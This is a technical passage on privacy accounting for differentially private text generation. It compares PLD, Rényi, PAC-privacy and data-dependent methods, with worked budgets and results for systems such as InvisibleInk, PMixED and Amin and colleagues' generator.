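Randomised response with ε0 = 0.1 is a simple example. One step has a privacy loss of 0.1 with probability 0.525 and −0.1 with probability 0.475. Over two steps, the total loss is 0.2 with probability 0.276, 0 with probability 0.499 and −0.2 with probability 0.226. At ε = 0.1, only the loss of 0.2 exceeds ε and contributes to δ, which is 0.276 × (1 − e^(−0.1)), or 0.026.

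The third step is slow if the software adds the tokens one at a time. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) speeds it up with the fast Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication. The software transforms the one-step distribution, raises each entry to the power m and transforms the result back. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) extends the method to steps that differ from each other and includes an error analysis for setting the grid to reach a desired accuracy. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) reduces the running time for m identical steps from about m^1.5 to about √m, so a text a hundred times longer takes about ten times as long to account for.

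The grid introduces a small error, and a total that is even slightly too low isn't a guarantee. *Enhancing Trade-offs in Privacy, Utility, and Computational Efficiency through MUltistage Sampling Technique* (2023) describes a version of the algorithm that runs the calculation three times, once with the loss density at each grid point and twice more with its smallest and largest values in each cell, to get a lower and an upper bound on δ. A simpler method rounds every loss up to the next grid point. With a spacing of 0.0001, this adds at most 0.1 to the total loss of a thousand tokens. *Connect the Dots* (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022) gives the best possible estimate on a given grid that never understates δ, which allows much coarser grids for the same accuracy.

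Cheng, Kim and Park (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, apply these tools to an image generator that, like a text generator, builds its output over many private steps. They report only totals that overestimate δ, and use an underestimate of δ to measure how much of their ε comes from the grid.

### The Gaussian limit

For long texts, the total can be estimated without software. The total loss is a sum of many small terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal. For the exponential mechanism with small ε0, the worst case is close to t = ε0/2, where each token's loss is ε0/2 or −ε0/2. The standard deviation of the total is then

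μ = ε0 · √m / 2

and its average is μ²/2. Adding Gaussian noise to a single number gives a loss with the same distribution, and for that case the relation between ε and δ is exact:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table uses this formula for the running example, at δ = 10^-6.

| Tokens (m) | μ | Gaussian limit | Rényi, sharper conversion | Rényi, simple conversion |
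|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 2.42 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 8.31 | 8.85 | 9.56 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | 35.6 | 37.4 | 38.8 |

At a hundred tokens or more, the sharper Rényi conversion is 5% to 8% above the limit. The limit is an estimate rather than a guarantee, and it can be too high or too low. At ten tokens it is slightly above the exact total for selections fixed in advance, which is 0.63. When the system also samples the records, the limit can be too low. Cheng and colleagues found that it fitted their subsampled generator poorly, especially at small δ.

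Steinke shows that growth with √m is unavoidable for mechanisms in general, and the Gaussian limit shows that this holds for token selection too. Dong and colleagues show that picking the most common item from a list of counts, an ordinary use of the exponential mechanism, can produce exactly the two-valued losses of the worst case. If a record shifts every token's odds in this way, the total loss has a standard deviation of 0.05√m, and no valid privacy bound for a thousand tokens can be lower than about 8.3. A guarantee has to cover this worst case, even though a generator whose notes mostly agree on the next token will usually leak less.

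The same μ also limits how accurately an attacker who reads the text can guess whether a certain patient's note was in the batch. If the odds are even beforehand, the best strategy in the worst case is right about 53% of the time after ten tokens, 60% after a hundred and 79% after a thousand. The (8.3, 10^-6) guarantee alone would allow near certainty, because it also has to hold for the rare texts that reveal the most.

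### Where Rényi accounting loses

Adding Rényi curves introduces no error if they describe the worst case exactly. The error comes from the conversion at the end, which uses a single order α. The sharper conversion replaces the exact fraction 1 − e^(ε−L), where L is a text's privacy loss, with a multiple of e^((α−1)L), which is never smaller and equals it at only one value of L. For a thousand tokens, the best order is about 4.15 and the two are equal only for texts whose loss exceeds ε by 0.28, so the conversion overstates how much every other text contributes to δ.

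Rényi accounting overestimates δ by a larger factor than ε. For a thousand-token text with ε = 8.85, the Rényi conversion gives a δ of 10^-6, while the Gaussian limit gives a true δ of about 1.8 × 10^-7. Making δ five times smaller raises ε only a little, so the overestimate in ε is about 0.5.

### When a Rényi accountant gives the smaller total

Researchers often call PLD accountants lossless because their final conversion is exact. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) shows that a Rényi accountant can still give a smaller total privacy loss in private training with fixed-size batches, where neighbouring datasets differ by a replaced record.

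PLD and Rényi accountants can use different worst cases. A dominating pair for a PLD accountant has to cover every ε at once. In Bok's setting, no single natural pair does this, so the accountant has to combine two, one for positive ε and one for negative ε. The combined pair is worse than anything a real training step can produce. A Rényi accountant only needs a pair that is worst at the order it uses, and Bok found one for each order, made from mixtures of two-dimensional Gaussians.

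The excess in the combined pair builds up over many steps. With many steps and a low sampling rate, both accountants approach a Gaussian limit. At a noise multiplier of 2, Bok's formulas give a μ² for the Rényi accountant that is 27% smaller than for the lossless one. In numerical tests, the Rényi accountant gave a smaller ε than the lossless one as the number of training steps grew, and the advantage was larger at higher sampling rates. For short runs, the lossless accountant was sometimes better. "Lossless" therefore refers only to the conversion, and the total can still be too high if the worst-case pair overstates the privacy loss.

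Bok's proof covers Gaussian noise in training but not token selection. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the first PLD for bounded-range selections in general, which is what is needed to check the running example. The losses in this PLD lie between −ε0 and ε0, with a density proportional to e^(x/2) at loss x. For a single selection and any ε, the PLD gives the smallest δ that covers every such mechanism.

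The combined distribution covers every value of t at once. The worst t for one selection is (ε + ε0)/2, which changes with ε, so the combined distribution is more spread out than the loss for any single t. Its variance is about ε0²/3, compared with ε0²/4 for the worst single case. Over a thousand tokens, using the combined distribution for every token gives a total ε of about 9.8, by the same normal approximation, while Rényi accounting gives 8.85. So the effect Bok describes also seems to occur in token selection, at least in this example, although there is no general theorem for it yet. An operator can compute both totals and report the smaller, since both are valid.

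PLD accounting is more useful when selections are only one part of a larger system. Ganev and colleagues study pipelines that prepare a table, repeatedly select the statistic that the synthetic data matches worst, measure it with Gaussian noise and sometimes train a model privately. Analysts usually describe the privacy loss of each part in the form that suits it best, then convert everything to a common form such as zCDP before adding, and the conversion loses precision. Using a PLD for every part avoids the conversion. In tests on combinations of exponential mechanisms and noisy counts, this gave a smaller ε than zCDP.

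They also describe each selection by the μ of a Gaussian mechanism that reveals at least as much. This gives smaller totals than zCDP when Gaussian noise uses most of the budget, but a larger total, about 10.9 for a thousand tokens, for a text made only of selections. PLD totals are generally valid only if the privacy parameters of every step are fixed in advance. The squares of the μ values, like zCDP totals, can still be added up when the system chooses each step's ε0 as it goes. A text generator that raises or lowers its temperature in response to what it has already written therefore needs either μ or zCDP accounting.

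## How many tokens a privacy budget buys

The calculations so far find the total ε for a text of known length. In practice, operators often start with a budget and need to know how many tokens it allows. With a total ε of 8, a total δ of 10^-6 and the running example's ε0 of 0.1, the budget allows between 80 and about 840 tokens, depending on the accounting method.

### Solving for the length

Under basic composition, the maximum length is the budget divided by the privacy loss per token, m = ε/ε0, which gives 80 tokens. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) uses the same method to bound the total ε of an AI agent's messages by L · 2Δ/τ for L tokens, where Δ is the sensitivity of the scores and τ is the temperature. This bound holds at δ = 0. An operator who can accept a δ of 10^-6 can send about ten times as much text with the same sampler.

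For advanced composition, the formula is a quadratic equation in √m. Writing A for √(2 ln(1/δ′)) and g for e^ε0 − 1, its solution is

√m = (√(A² + 4gε/ε0) − A) / 2g,

and the running example gives 149 tokens.

Rényi accounting takes two steps. Inverting the simple conversion turns the budget into a total ρ, and dividing by one token's ρ, written ρ1 here, gives the length:

ρ = (√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √(ln(1/δ)))², m = ρ/ρ1.

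A budget of ε = 8 allows a total ρ of 0.910. The generic curve uses ρ1 = 0.005 per token, which allows 181 tokens, and the bounded-range curve uses ρ1 = 0.00125, which allows 727. The sharper conversion has no formula for the total ρ, but a numerical search gives 1.052, which allows 841 tokens with the bounded-range curve.

| Total ε | Plain sum | Advanced composition | Rényi, generic curve | Rényi, bounded-range curve | Bounded-range curve, sharper conversion |
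|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 19 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 29 | 117 | 148 |
| 8 | 80 | 149 | 181 | 727 | 841 |

At ε = 8, the Gaussian limit implies that the budget allows about 940 tokens in the worst case, so exact accounting would add only about a hundred more.

When ε is small, the total ρ is roughly ε²/(4 ln(1/δ)), so halving ε cuts the text to about a quarter of its length, whereas the plain sum suggests half. Changing δ affects the length more than it affected the total ε. Lowering δ from 10^-6 to 10^-12 reduces the 727 tokens to 406.

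### Choosing the per-token cost for a given length

Many texts have a natural length, such as a discharge note of about 500 tokens. The operator then has to find the largest ε0 that fits. With the bounded-range curve, each token costs ε0²/8, so

ε0 = √(8ρ/m).

Doubling m divides ε0 by √2, whereas the plain sum would divide it by 2. The next table uses ε = 8 and the sharper conversion. It also lists the number of prompts needed per token when the clipping range c is 10 and the temperature τ is 2, as in the running example.

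| Tokens (m) | Largest ε0, plain sum | Prompts | Largest ε0, Rényi | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 125 | 0.29 | 35 |
| 500 | 0.016 | 625 | 0.13 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 1,250 | 0.092 | 109 |
| 2,000 | 0.004 | 2,500 | 0.065 | 155 |

To generate 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the operator can use 155 prompts instead of 109, raise the temperature from 2 to 2.8, or narrow the clipping range from 10 to about 7. Amin and colleagues' text had degenerated at a temperature of 2.25, and tighter clipping makes nonsense tokens more likely, so adding prompts is the realistic choice in their system. The model runs once per prompt for every token, so doubling the length this way multiplies the number of runs by about 2.8.

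### InvisibleInk: a maximum length set in advance

InvisibleInk, the system of Vinod and colleagues described earlier, makes this calculation part of its design. The operator chooses a total ρ, a maximum length T and a number of private reference texts B, and the system derives its clipping range from them. Its guarantee is

ρ = T · C² / (2B²τ²).

This is the bounded-range formula again. The averaged scores have sensitivity C/B, which makes ε0 equal to 2C/(Bτ), and ε0²/8 is C²/(2B²τ²) per token. Solving for the clipping range gives

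C = Bτ · √(2ρ/T).

With seven references, a temperature of 1.2, 500 tokens and δ = 10^-6, the clipping range C is 0.66 at ε = 10 and 0.08 at ε = 1. A later passage in the paper prints the square root as a divisor. That version makes C about 107 at ε = 10, which clips almost nothing and provides almost no privacy.

C can be this small because the system clips only the change each reference makes to the public scores, which the model gives without any reference. On medical notes, a range of about 1 leaves more than 95% of the scores unchanged. A smaller range moves the output closer to the public model's, so the text stays fluent but contains less information from the references.

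If C = 1 is the smallest acceptable range, the formula gives the longest text that a budget allows. The next table lists these lengths for a temperature of 1.1 and δ = 10^-6.

| References per text (B) | Tokens at ε = 1 | Tokens at ε = 3 | Tokens at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 21 | 182 |
| 15 | 13 | 100 | 838 |
| 31 | 56 | 430 | 3,579 |

The length of text a privacy budget allows grows with the square of the number of references, so doubling the references quadruples it. The system can still write 500 tokens from seven references at ε = 1, but it then follows the public model almost completely.

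The limit applies to each batch of references, not to the whole dataset. If each reference belongs to only one batch, and references are assigned to batches without regard to their contents, a thousand synthetic notes have the same privacy guarantee as one. The number of notes is at most the number of records divided by the batch size B. For a dataset of 1,013 court cases, batches of 127 would yield fewer than ten texts, while batches of seven yield 144.

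Setting T in advance lets the operator know the guarantee before the run, but it can make the clipping range narrower than necessary. Real discharge notes in the tests averaged 298 tokens, and the system planned for 500, so the clipping range was about 23% narrower than a 298-token limit would have allowed. Amin and colleagues' system spends most of its budget only on tokens that a noisy test selects. Vinod and colleagues found that it chose about a quarter of tokens privately, but nobody knows the exact share before a run.

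InvisibleInk also limits which tokens the model can choose. Ordinary generators often sample only from the k most likely tokens, because a vocabulary of 32,000 or more contains many poor choices, and their small probabilities add up. Choosing the top k from the private scores would allow infinite privacy losses, the problem that DP-OPT's threshold addresses. InvisibleInk instead builds the list from the public scores and lowers the cut-off by 2C/B. Clipping prevents any single reference from moving a score by more than C/B, so the lower cut-off keeps every token that one reference could have lifted into the top k. The list doesn't depend on any private record, so it adds nothing to ρ. At ε = 10 with k = 100, the list averaged 113 tokens.

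The definition of neighbouring datasets also affects InvisibleInk, but in the opposite direction from the effect described earlier for Amin and colleagues' method. InvisibleInk's sensitivity is C/B when an empty text replaces one reference, because the empty text gives exactly the public scores. If zeros replace that reference's scores instead, the sensitivity doubles, ρ quadruples, and the same budget covers a quarter as many tokens.

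### What the savings and scores show

Vinod and colleagues tested InvisibleInk on hospital discharge notes, Yelp reviews and the court cases, mostly with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. For the hospital notes they generated 1,000 texts of up to 500 tokens. They compared systems by their MAUVE scores, which measure how closely the generated collection resembles the real one after each text is converted to a vector. A perfect match scores 100%.

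At ε = 10 on hospital notes, InvisibleInk scored about 71–74% with 8 to 16 model runs per token, while Amin and colleagues' method needed 64 to 128 runs to score 70–72%. The claimed eightfold saving is based on this comparison, which favoured the older method because Vinod and colleagues used half its proper sensitivity. The gap in running time was smaller. Generating a thousand 500-token notes took about 4 hours for InvisibleInk with 15 references and about 12 hours for the older method with 127.

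The table shows MAUVE scores for the hospital notes. Writing them with no private references at all scored 68.6%.

| ε | InvisibleInk, 7 references | InvisibleInk, 31 references | Amin and colleagues, 127 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9 | 69.2 | no text |
| 3 | 69.0 | 70.9 | 55.2 |
| 5 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| 10 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 70.1 |

The private notes improve modestly on the public-only score. With seven references, they add 3.4 points at ε = 10 and nothing at ε = 1, which is consistent with a clipping range of 0.08. With 31 references, they add 6.4 points at ε = 10. At tight budgets, the system's main advantage is that it falls back to readable public text, while the older method uses its whole budget on the noisy test and produces no text.

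Llama 3 8B, a larger model, did worse, scoring 62.9% at both ε = 1 and ε = 10 with k = 100 and seven references. Vinod and colleagues attribute the low scores to safety training that discourages the model from writing medical records. The references probably contributed little as well, since raising ε tenfold did not change the score.

MAUVE is also an imperfect measure for long texts because the software uses only the start of each one. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the score does fall as texts get longer and less coherent, as a length comparison requires. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists five commonly used embedding models, the programs that turn texts into vectors, and finds that their limits range from 75 to 256 tokens. It also finds that weaker models can inflate the score. Vinod and colleagues used a stronger model, but it stops at 384 tokens, so the last 116 tokens of a full-length note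 never affected the score.

A high MAUVE score doesn't guarantee that synthetic text preserves useful facts, either. *ContinuousBench* (2026) tests whether a model can learn facts from private synthetic text. On one of its datasets, MAUVE stayed fairly high under differential privacy while accuracy on questions about the original texts dropped sharply. MAUVE is therefore more useful to a hospital that needs realistic-looking notes than to one that needs the notes to preserve which treatments worked.

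On Yelp reviews, Vinod and colleagues also trained a classifier on 500 synthetic reviews to recognise 50 combinations of business type and rating. It reached 33.0% accuracy with text InvisibleInk generated from seven references and 29.4% with text the older method generated from 127. They warn that text can score well on such tests by containing the right keywords. AdaPMixED, another private generator, produced reviews of 30 tokens or fewer on average, yet the classifier trained on them identified the business type 57% of the time, against 10% by chance.

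### PMixED and the pull towards the public model

PMixED starts from models trained on the private records instead of prompts that contain them. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, divided a private corpus into 80 separate parts and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on each. For every token, the system

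1. selects each copy at random with probability 3%;
2. mixes each selected copy's next-token probabilities with those of the public GPT-2, giving the private copy a weight λ between 0 and 1;
3. averages the mixtures and draws the next token from the result.

PMixED sets λ, the weight on the private models, as high as it can while keeping the Rényi divergence between the mixture and the public model below a limit. It divides its total Rényi budget, ε_G, equally over T tokens. When the share per token is small and there is no random selection of copies, the allowed divergence at each token is about N · ε_G/(4T), where N is the number of copies. The divergence grows with the square of λ when λ is small, so doubling T divides λ by about √2. This resembles the tradeoff between length and ε0 above, except that longer outputs rely more on the public model instead of becoming more random.

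Flemings and colleagues measured this fading with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to real text. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the public model's perplexity was 38.6 and that of a model fine-tuned without privacy was 25.1. PMixED reached 32.0 at ε = 8 with a budget of 1,024 tokens, just under half of the possible improvement. Increasing the budget eightfold, to 8,192 tokens, raised perplexity by 1.6 points. This removed about a quarter of PMixED's gain and left a little over a third of the possible improvement.

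Neighbouring datasets differ by an entire part of the corpus, so the guarantee protects all the records in that part together. If all of one person's documents are in the same part, the guarantee also protects that person.

### A comparison from a hundred tokens to a million

In September 2026, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* compared PMixed with a generator based on PAC ("probably approximately correct") privacy. Differential privacy compares any two neighbouring datasets, whereas PAC privacy assumes that the secret dataset S was drawn at random from a known distribution, for example as a random half of a pool of records. It then limits the mutual information I between S and everything the system releases. I is the average amount that the output reveals about S, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

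A limit on I limits every attack. Take an attacker who wants to know whether a record is in S and starts with even odds. If p is the attacker's probability of being right after seeing the output, then

p · ln(2p) + (1 − p) · ln(2(1 − p)) ≤ I.

A limit of 0.111 nats keeps p at or below 73%, the same cap that ε = 1 gives.

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) proves that mutual information adds linearly over many answers, even when an adversary chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The system has to track what the adversary could have inferred so far and set the noise accordingly. If each token may reveal at most b nats, a text of T tokens reveals at most bT. For small totals, the attacker's advantage over guessing is at most about √(bT/2), so a text a hundred times longer raises this bound tenfold. Privacy loss also adds linearly in differential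 privacy when measured by ρ, and the square root appears only when ρ is converted to ε.

The generator uses 128 subsets, called worlds, of a pool of 2,064 records. Each record is in exactly 64 worlds, and one randomly chosen world is the secret. The researchers fine-tuned a small add-on to GPT-2 for each world. At every token, the public model proposes 200 candidates and each of the 128 models votes for one. The generator adds noise to the secret world's vote in proportion to how much the worlds disagree, with no noise if they all agree, and releases the winning token. Running all 128 models together took about five times as long per token as running one.

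The comparison set the same 73% limit for both systems on the accuracy of guessing whether a record was used. The table shows how much of its possible improvement over the public model each system kept, measured by how often it correctly predicted the next word piece in held-out Wikipedia text. The generous PMixed column treats the target ε as if it were already a Rényi budget, while the rigorous one first converts it to a Rényi budget, as the official software does.

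| Tokens (T) | PAC privacy | PMixED, generous | PMixED, rigorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 56% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 37% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 19% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 8% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 3% | 1% |

Under the generous reading, PMixED's accuracy fell from 26.4% at a hundred tokens to 24.5% at a million, compared with 24.4% for the public model alone. At long lengths, the best settings found had a sampling rate so low that the system often used no private model. At a million tokens, the public model alone answered 85% of queries under the generous reading and 98% under the rigorous one.

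The PAC-private generator's accuracy stayed at about 30.9% even when b fell from 2^-4 to 2^-32 nats per token. At 2^-32, the attacker is at most 51.08% likely to be right after a million tokens, and the budget of 0.111 nats would cover more than 470 million tokens.

The explanation is that the models usually agree. In a sample of 65,000 positions, all 128 chose the same most likely token 83% of the time, and there the generator releases the private models' answer without noise, whatever the budget. At the remaining positions, a small b makes the choice among the worlds' votes nearly random, but there are usually only two or three distinct votes. A random pick also lost little because the most popular vote was often wrong. In the disputed cases where some model had voted for the correct token, the majority was right only 52% of the time.

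Some of PMixED's disadvantage comes from how it was tested. The corpus was small, and the researchers allowed at most 32 parts instead of the 80 in the original experiments. More parts would increase the benefit of random selection, and PMixED's search chose the largest number available every time. The researchers also used their own implementation of PMixED. With 32 parts, PMixED protects about 64 articles at a time, a stricter requirement than hiding whether one article was used.

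The accuracy figures also describe single predictions after real text, so they don't show how a million generated tokens would read. In a separate test that generated up to 256 tokens, 82.5% of three-token sequences were repeats when the system always chose the most likely token, but the public model's text was just as repetitive. Sampling with random numbers shared by all the worlds lowered the rate to about 5%, close to human text. Repetition also makes the models agree more, which lowers the measured privacy loss, so a long, repetitive text looks safer than one of normal quality would be.

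### Equal attack limits, different protection

The two systems had the same limit on one attack, but their guarantees rule out different things. Mutual information is an average, so a system could reveal the secret world outright 2.3% of the time, and nothing otherwise, and still stay within 0.111 nats. Under (1, 10^-5)-differential privacy, the probability of such a disclosure is at most 10^-5. The Gaussian noise in the PAC-private system doesn't behave this way, but the mutual-information limit alone would permit it.

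PAC privacy also depends on the assumed distribution. When the models agree on a token, releasing it uses none of the privacy budget, because the token reveals nothing about which of the 128 worlds is real. Differential privacy instead compares against a dataset from which a record is missing altogether. All 128 models help produce the output whichever world is the secret, and any given record was used to train half of them. The models can therefore agree on a token because of records in the pool, so an output that reveals nothing about the secret world can still depend strongly on one person's data.

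The study's researchers planted 16 test strings, known as canaries, in the pool, some of them up to 64 times, but no model learned to produce one. In a separate pilot, even 4,096 repetitions didn't make a canary the most likely token. The researchers therefore forced every model whose world contained a canary to vote for it. Without noise, an attacker could tell almost perfectly whether the secret world contained the canary. With b = 2^-16, the attacker did no better than chance, but the system still wrote the canary in 49–51% of trials when the secret world contained it and in 51% when it didn't.

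If the canary were a patient's phone number, the number would be public, even though nobody could tell whether the patient's note was in the secret half of the data. Differential privacy instead compares the system's outputs with and without the note in the whole pool. Without the note, no model would vote for the number, so the system would never write it. An output that appears half the time with a record and never without it requires a δ of at least 0.5 for any ε.

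For a generator with a total ε of 8 and δ of 10^-6, a string that would otherwise appear with probability p can appear with probability at most 2,981p + 10^-6. If the model would write the phone number by chance once in ten billion texts, the limit is about 1.3 in a million. This limit protects strings that come from a single record. If the same number appears in dozens of notes, removing one of them changes little, and a private generator may still repeat it.

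## Releasing more text without paying for every token

A privacy budget limits m, the number of private choices a system can make from the same records. The released text can be much longer than m tokens if a public model supplies some of the tokens, or if different texts use different records. In 2024, Amin and colleagues combined these two ideas and generated thousands of synthetic examples, where earlier private prediction methods had produced fewer than ten.

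### Different records for each text

Suppose a hospital splits 100,000 notes into 400 batches of 250 and generates text from each batch separately. Each note belongs to one batch, so adding or removing it can only affect that batch's text. The other 399 texts have the same distribution either way, so they add no Rényi divergence, and all 400 batches together have the same ρ as one. This rule is called parallel composition.

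With the settings that gave Amin and colleagues good text (s = 250, c = 10 and τ = 2), each private token adds 0.0002 to ρ. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, the simple conversion allows 87 private tokens per batch, and the sharper one allows 121. Under the simple conversion, the limit rises to about 740 at ε = 3 and 6,800 at ε = 10. At 87 private tokens each, about a short paragraph, 400 batches yield about 35,000.

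Parallel composition requires that the choice of batch for a record depend only on that record, not on the others. Amin and colleagues suggest using a hash function, which turns each prompt into a number that determines its batch. Hashed batches vary in size. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the system divides by the expected size s, but it does affect the text. If a batch receives 220 prompts instead of 250, its averaged scores are 12% too small, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from 2 to 2.27, above the 2.25 at which text had already degenerated.

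Their experiments used fixed-size batches from a shuffled list instead, and they say the theorem doesn't strictly cover this. An extra record can push another one into a different batch, so two batches change. One has a replaced prompt, which doubles the sensitivity and quadruples ρ, and the other has an added prompt. Adding the two values of ρ gives the simplest bound, five times the theorem's ρ, which raises an ε of 1 to about 2.3. The true increase may be smaller, since an observer doesn't know which batches changed.

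A patient with several notes gets less protection, especially if the notes are in the same batch. If a patient has four notes in four different batches, ρ is four times as large for that patient and ε rises from 1 to about 2. If all four are in the same batch, the averaged scores can move four times as far, so ρ is sixteen times as large and ε is about 4.2. Sorting notes into batches by topic makes this more likely, because one patient's notes tend to be similar.

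### Tokens from a public model

Much of a synthetic note, such as its headings and stock phrases, can be predicted without any private records. Amin and colleagues' system runs one extra prompt that contains no private data, and takes the next token from it whenever its prediction is close enough to those of the private prompts. The comparison uses the private records, so it needs noise too.

1. It adds Laplace noise of scale σ to a fixed threshold θ.
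2. For each new token, it averages the private prompts' next-token probabilities and measures their distance from the public prompt's probabilities. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, which is at most 2 when the batch has the expected size. The system adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 2σ to it.
3. If the noisy distance is below the noisy threshold, the system draws the token from the public prediction.
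4. Otherwise, it draws the token from the clipped and averaged private scores, counts one private token and draws new noise for the threshold.

This test is an example of the sparse vector technique, which Dwork and others introduced in 2009. A run of "below" results adds the same privacy loss however long it is. One record moves every distance by at most 1/s, so if the noisy threshold also rises by 1/s, every distance that was below it stays below it. With Laplace noise of scale σ on the threshold, that shift changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^(1/(sσ)), and the one shift covers the whole run. The noise on the distance that finally exceeds the threshold must also shift, by at most 2/s. That noise has scale 2σ, so the shift contributes another factor of at most e^(1/(sσ)). The run therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2/(sσ), and the generic ε²/2 rule gives ρ = 2/(sσ)².

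For a batch that produces at most r private tokens, Amin and colleagues' theorem adds this to the cost of choosing the tokens:

ρ = r · ( ½ · (c/(sτ))² + 2/(sσ)² ).

The number of public tokens does not appear in the formula, but the test can still use more of the budget than the private tokens do. The next table shows this for their settings at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, with the simple conversion. It assumes that a fifth of all tokens are private, the lowest share Amin and colleagues report, which was for highly structured data.

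| Noise scale σ | ρ per private token | Private tokens per batch | All tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.0002 | 87 | 87 |
| 0.4 | 0.0004 | 43 | 215 |
| 0.2 | 0.0010 | 17 | 85 |
| 0.1 | 0.0034 | 5 | 25 |

At σ = 0.2, the test uses four times as much of the budget as the token, so using public tokens saves nothing. More noise makes the test use less of the budget but also makes it less reliable. At σ = 0.4, the noise on each distance averages 0.8 in size, while the distances range from 0 to 2, so the system often draws a token from the wrong source. A larger batch doesn't change this balance, because it reduces both parts of ρ by the same factor.

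Structured data benefits most. In their 2024 experiment, Amin and colleagues used about 27,000 real film records, in batches of 255, to generate new records in JSON, a format with fixed field names and punctuation. The table shows the results at ε = 1. A valid record has all six required fields, with values of the right type. The last column is the product of the first two numbers in each row.

| Temperature | Threshold θ | Records generated | Share valid | Valid records |
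|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No public tokens | 94 | 74% | 70 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 290 | 89% | 257 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 893 | 93% | 831 |
| 2.5 | No public tokens | 138 | 1.5% | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.9 | 357 | 64% | 228 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1,178 | 73% | 857 |

Without public tokens, the system produced only about one record per batch. At a temperature of 2, it produced about twelve times as many valid records with the higher threshold. At a temperature of 2.5, the public tokens kept the format intact, whereas private sampling alone almost always broke it.

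However, these scores measure only format. A threshold of 1.5 accepts the public prediction unless the two distributions barely overlap, so the public model may have invented much of the content. The films came from Wikipedia, which is usually in such models' training data. A hospital's private records are unlikely to be, so a high threshold could produce well-formed notes that contain little from the hospital's own patients.

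The 2024 results on ordinary text were more modest. Amin and colleagues put synthetic news articles in another model's prompt and asked it to classify real ones. At ε = 1, accuracy was 75.9% with four synthetic examples and 78.7% with 64, compared with 84.7% for 64 real examples and 24.8% for none. The stated ε covers a single generation run but not the tuning, and for another set of experiments they chose the generation settings by testing on a tenth of the real training data.

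Later work has improved on this system. InvisibleInk, described earlier, needs far fewer prompts. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 method's news articles looked little like the real collection, with a MAUVE score of 15.6% at ε = 10, while two samples of real articles scored 87.2% against each other. Using a different version of the generating model and putting two examples in each prompt raised the score to 63.3%. Grouping similar articles into the same batch raised it to 69.2%, probably because an average over unrelated articles resembles none of them. The groups came from a public dataset, and counting how many private articles fell into each used an ε of only 0.1.

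### Charging less when the prompts agree

The privacy loss of 0.0002 per token is the worst case, in which one record moves the scores as far as clipping allows. Usually the prompts produce nearly the same scores, so removing one changes almost nothing. Data-dependent accounting measures the change on the actual records and adds only the corresponding loss to the total.

*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) extends PMixED, which mixes the predictions of models fine-tuned on separate parts of the private data with those of a public model. For every token, the new system, AdaPMixED, recomputes the mixture without each private model in turn and adds the largest Rényi divergence between the full and recomputed mixtures to the running privacy loss. It also has a noisy screening step, whose purpose is the opposite of the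 sparse vector test's. If the private and public predictions differ greatly, AdaPMixED uses the public prediction alone, because PMixED would give the private models little weight anyway.

For 9,728 predictions on Wikipedia text, the standard analysis of PMixED gave a total ε of 4.40. Screening alone reduced it to 4.14, data-dependent accounting alone to 0.96, and the two together to 0.92. Perplexity also improved, from 38.1 to 31.8, because the tighter accounting let the system rely more on its private models. The conversion from Rényi to (ε, δ) accounted for 0.45 of the 0.92, and at a given order that part doesn't grow with the number of tokens. For 99,840 predictions, ε was 5.25 and perplexity was 30.0, compared with 32.5 for a model trained privately at ε = 8.

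The 2025 clustering work uses a different kind of data-dependent accounting. For each candidate token, the system takes the median of the prompts' clipped scores instead of the average. Suppose five prompts give "insulin" scores of 8.0, 9.0, 9.1, 9.2 and 10.0. Adding a sixth prompt with the lowest possible score, −10, lowers the average from 9.06 to 5.88, but the median only from 9.1 to 9.05. The further apart the middle scores are, the more one record can move the median, so the accounting assigns the token a larger privacy loss. Before taking the median, the system shifts each prompt's scores so that the highest is c. Otherwise, prompts that give the same probabilities could have very different scores.

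A text's privacy loss is the plain sum of its tokens' losses, and a collection's loss is the largest loss among its batches. The table compares the median with the average for the same amount of text and computation. All ε values include the 0.1 for clustering.

| Dataset | ε with the average | ε with the median | MAUVE with the average | MAUVE with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 10 | 2.50 | 69.2% | 71.3% |
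| Yelp reviews | 10 | 2.31 | 44.9% | 46.0% |
| New York Times topics | 10 | 5.14 | 71.6% | 68.1% |

The two ε columns give different kinds of guarantee. An ε of 10 with the average holds for any dataset and any output, apart from the allowance for δ, but the 2.50 holds only for this dataset and the text generated in this run. Another run could give a different figure. The operator learns the figure only after the run, so a hospital could not promise it to patients in advance.

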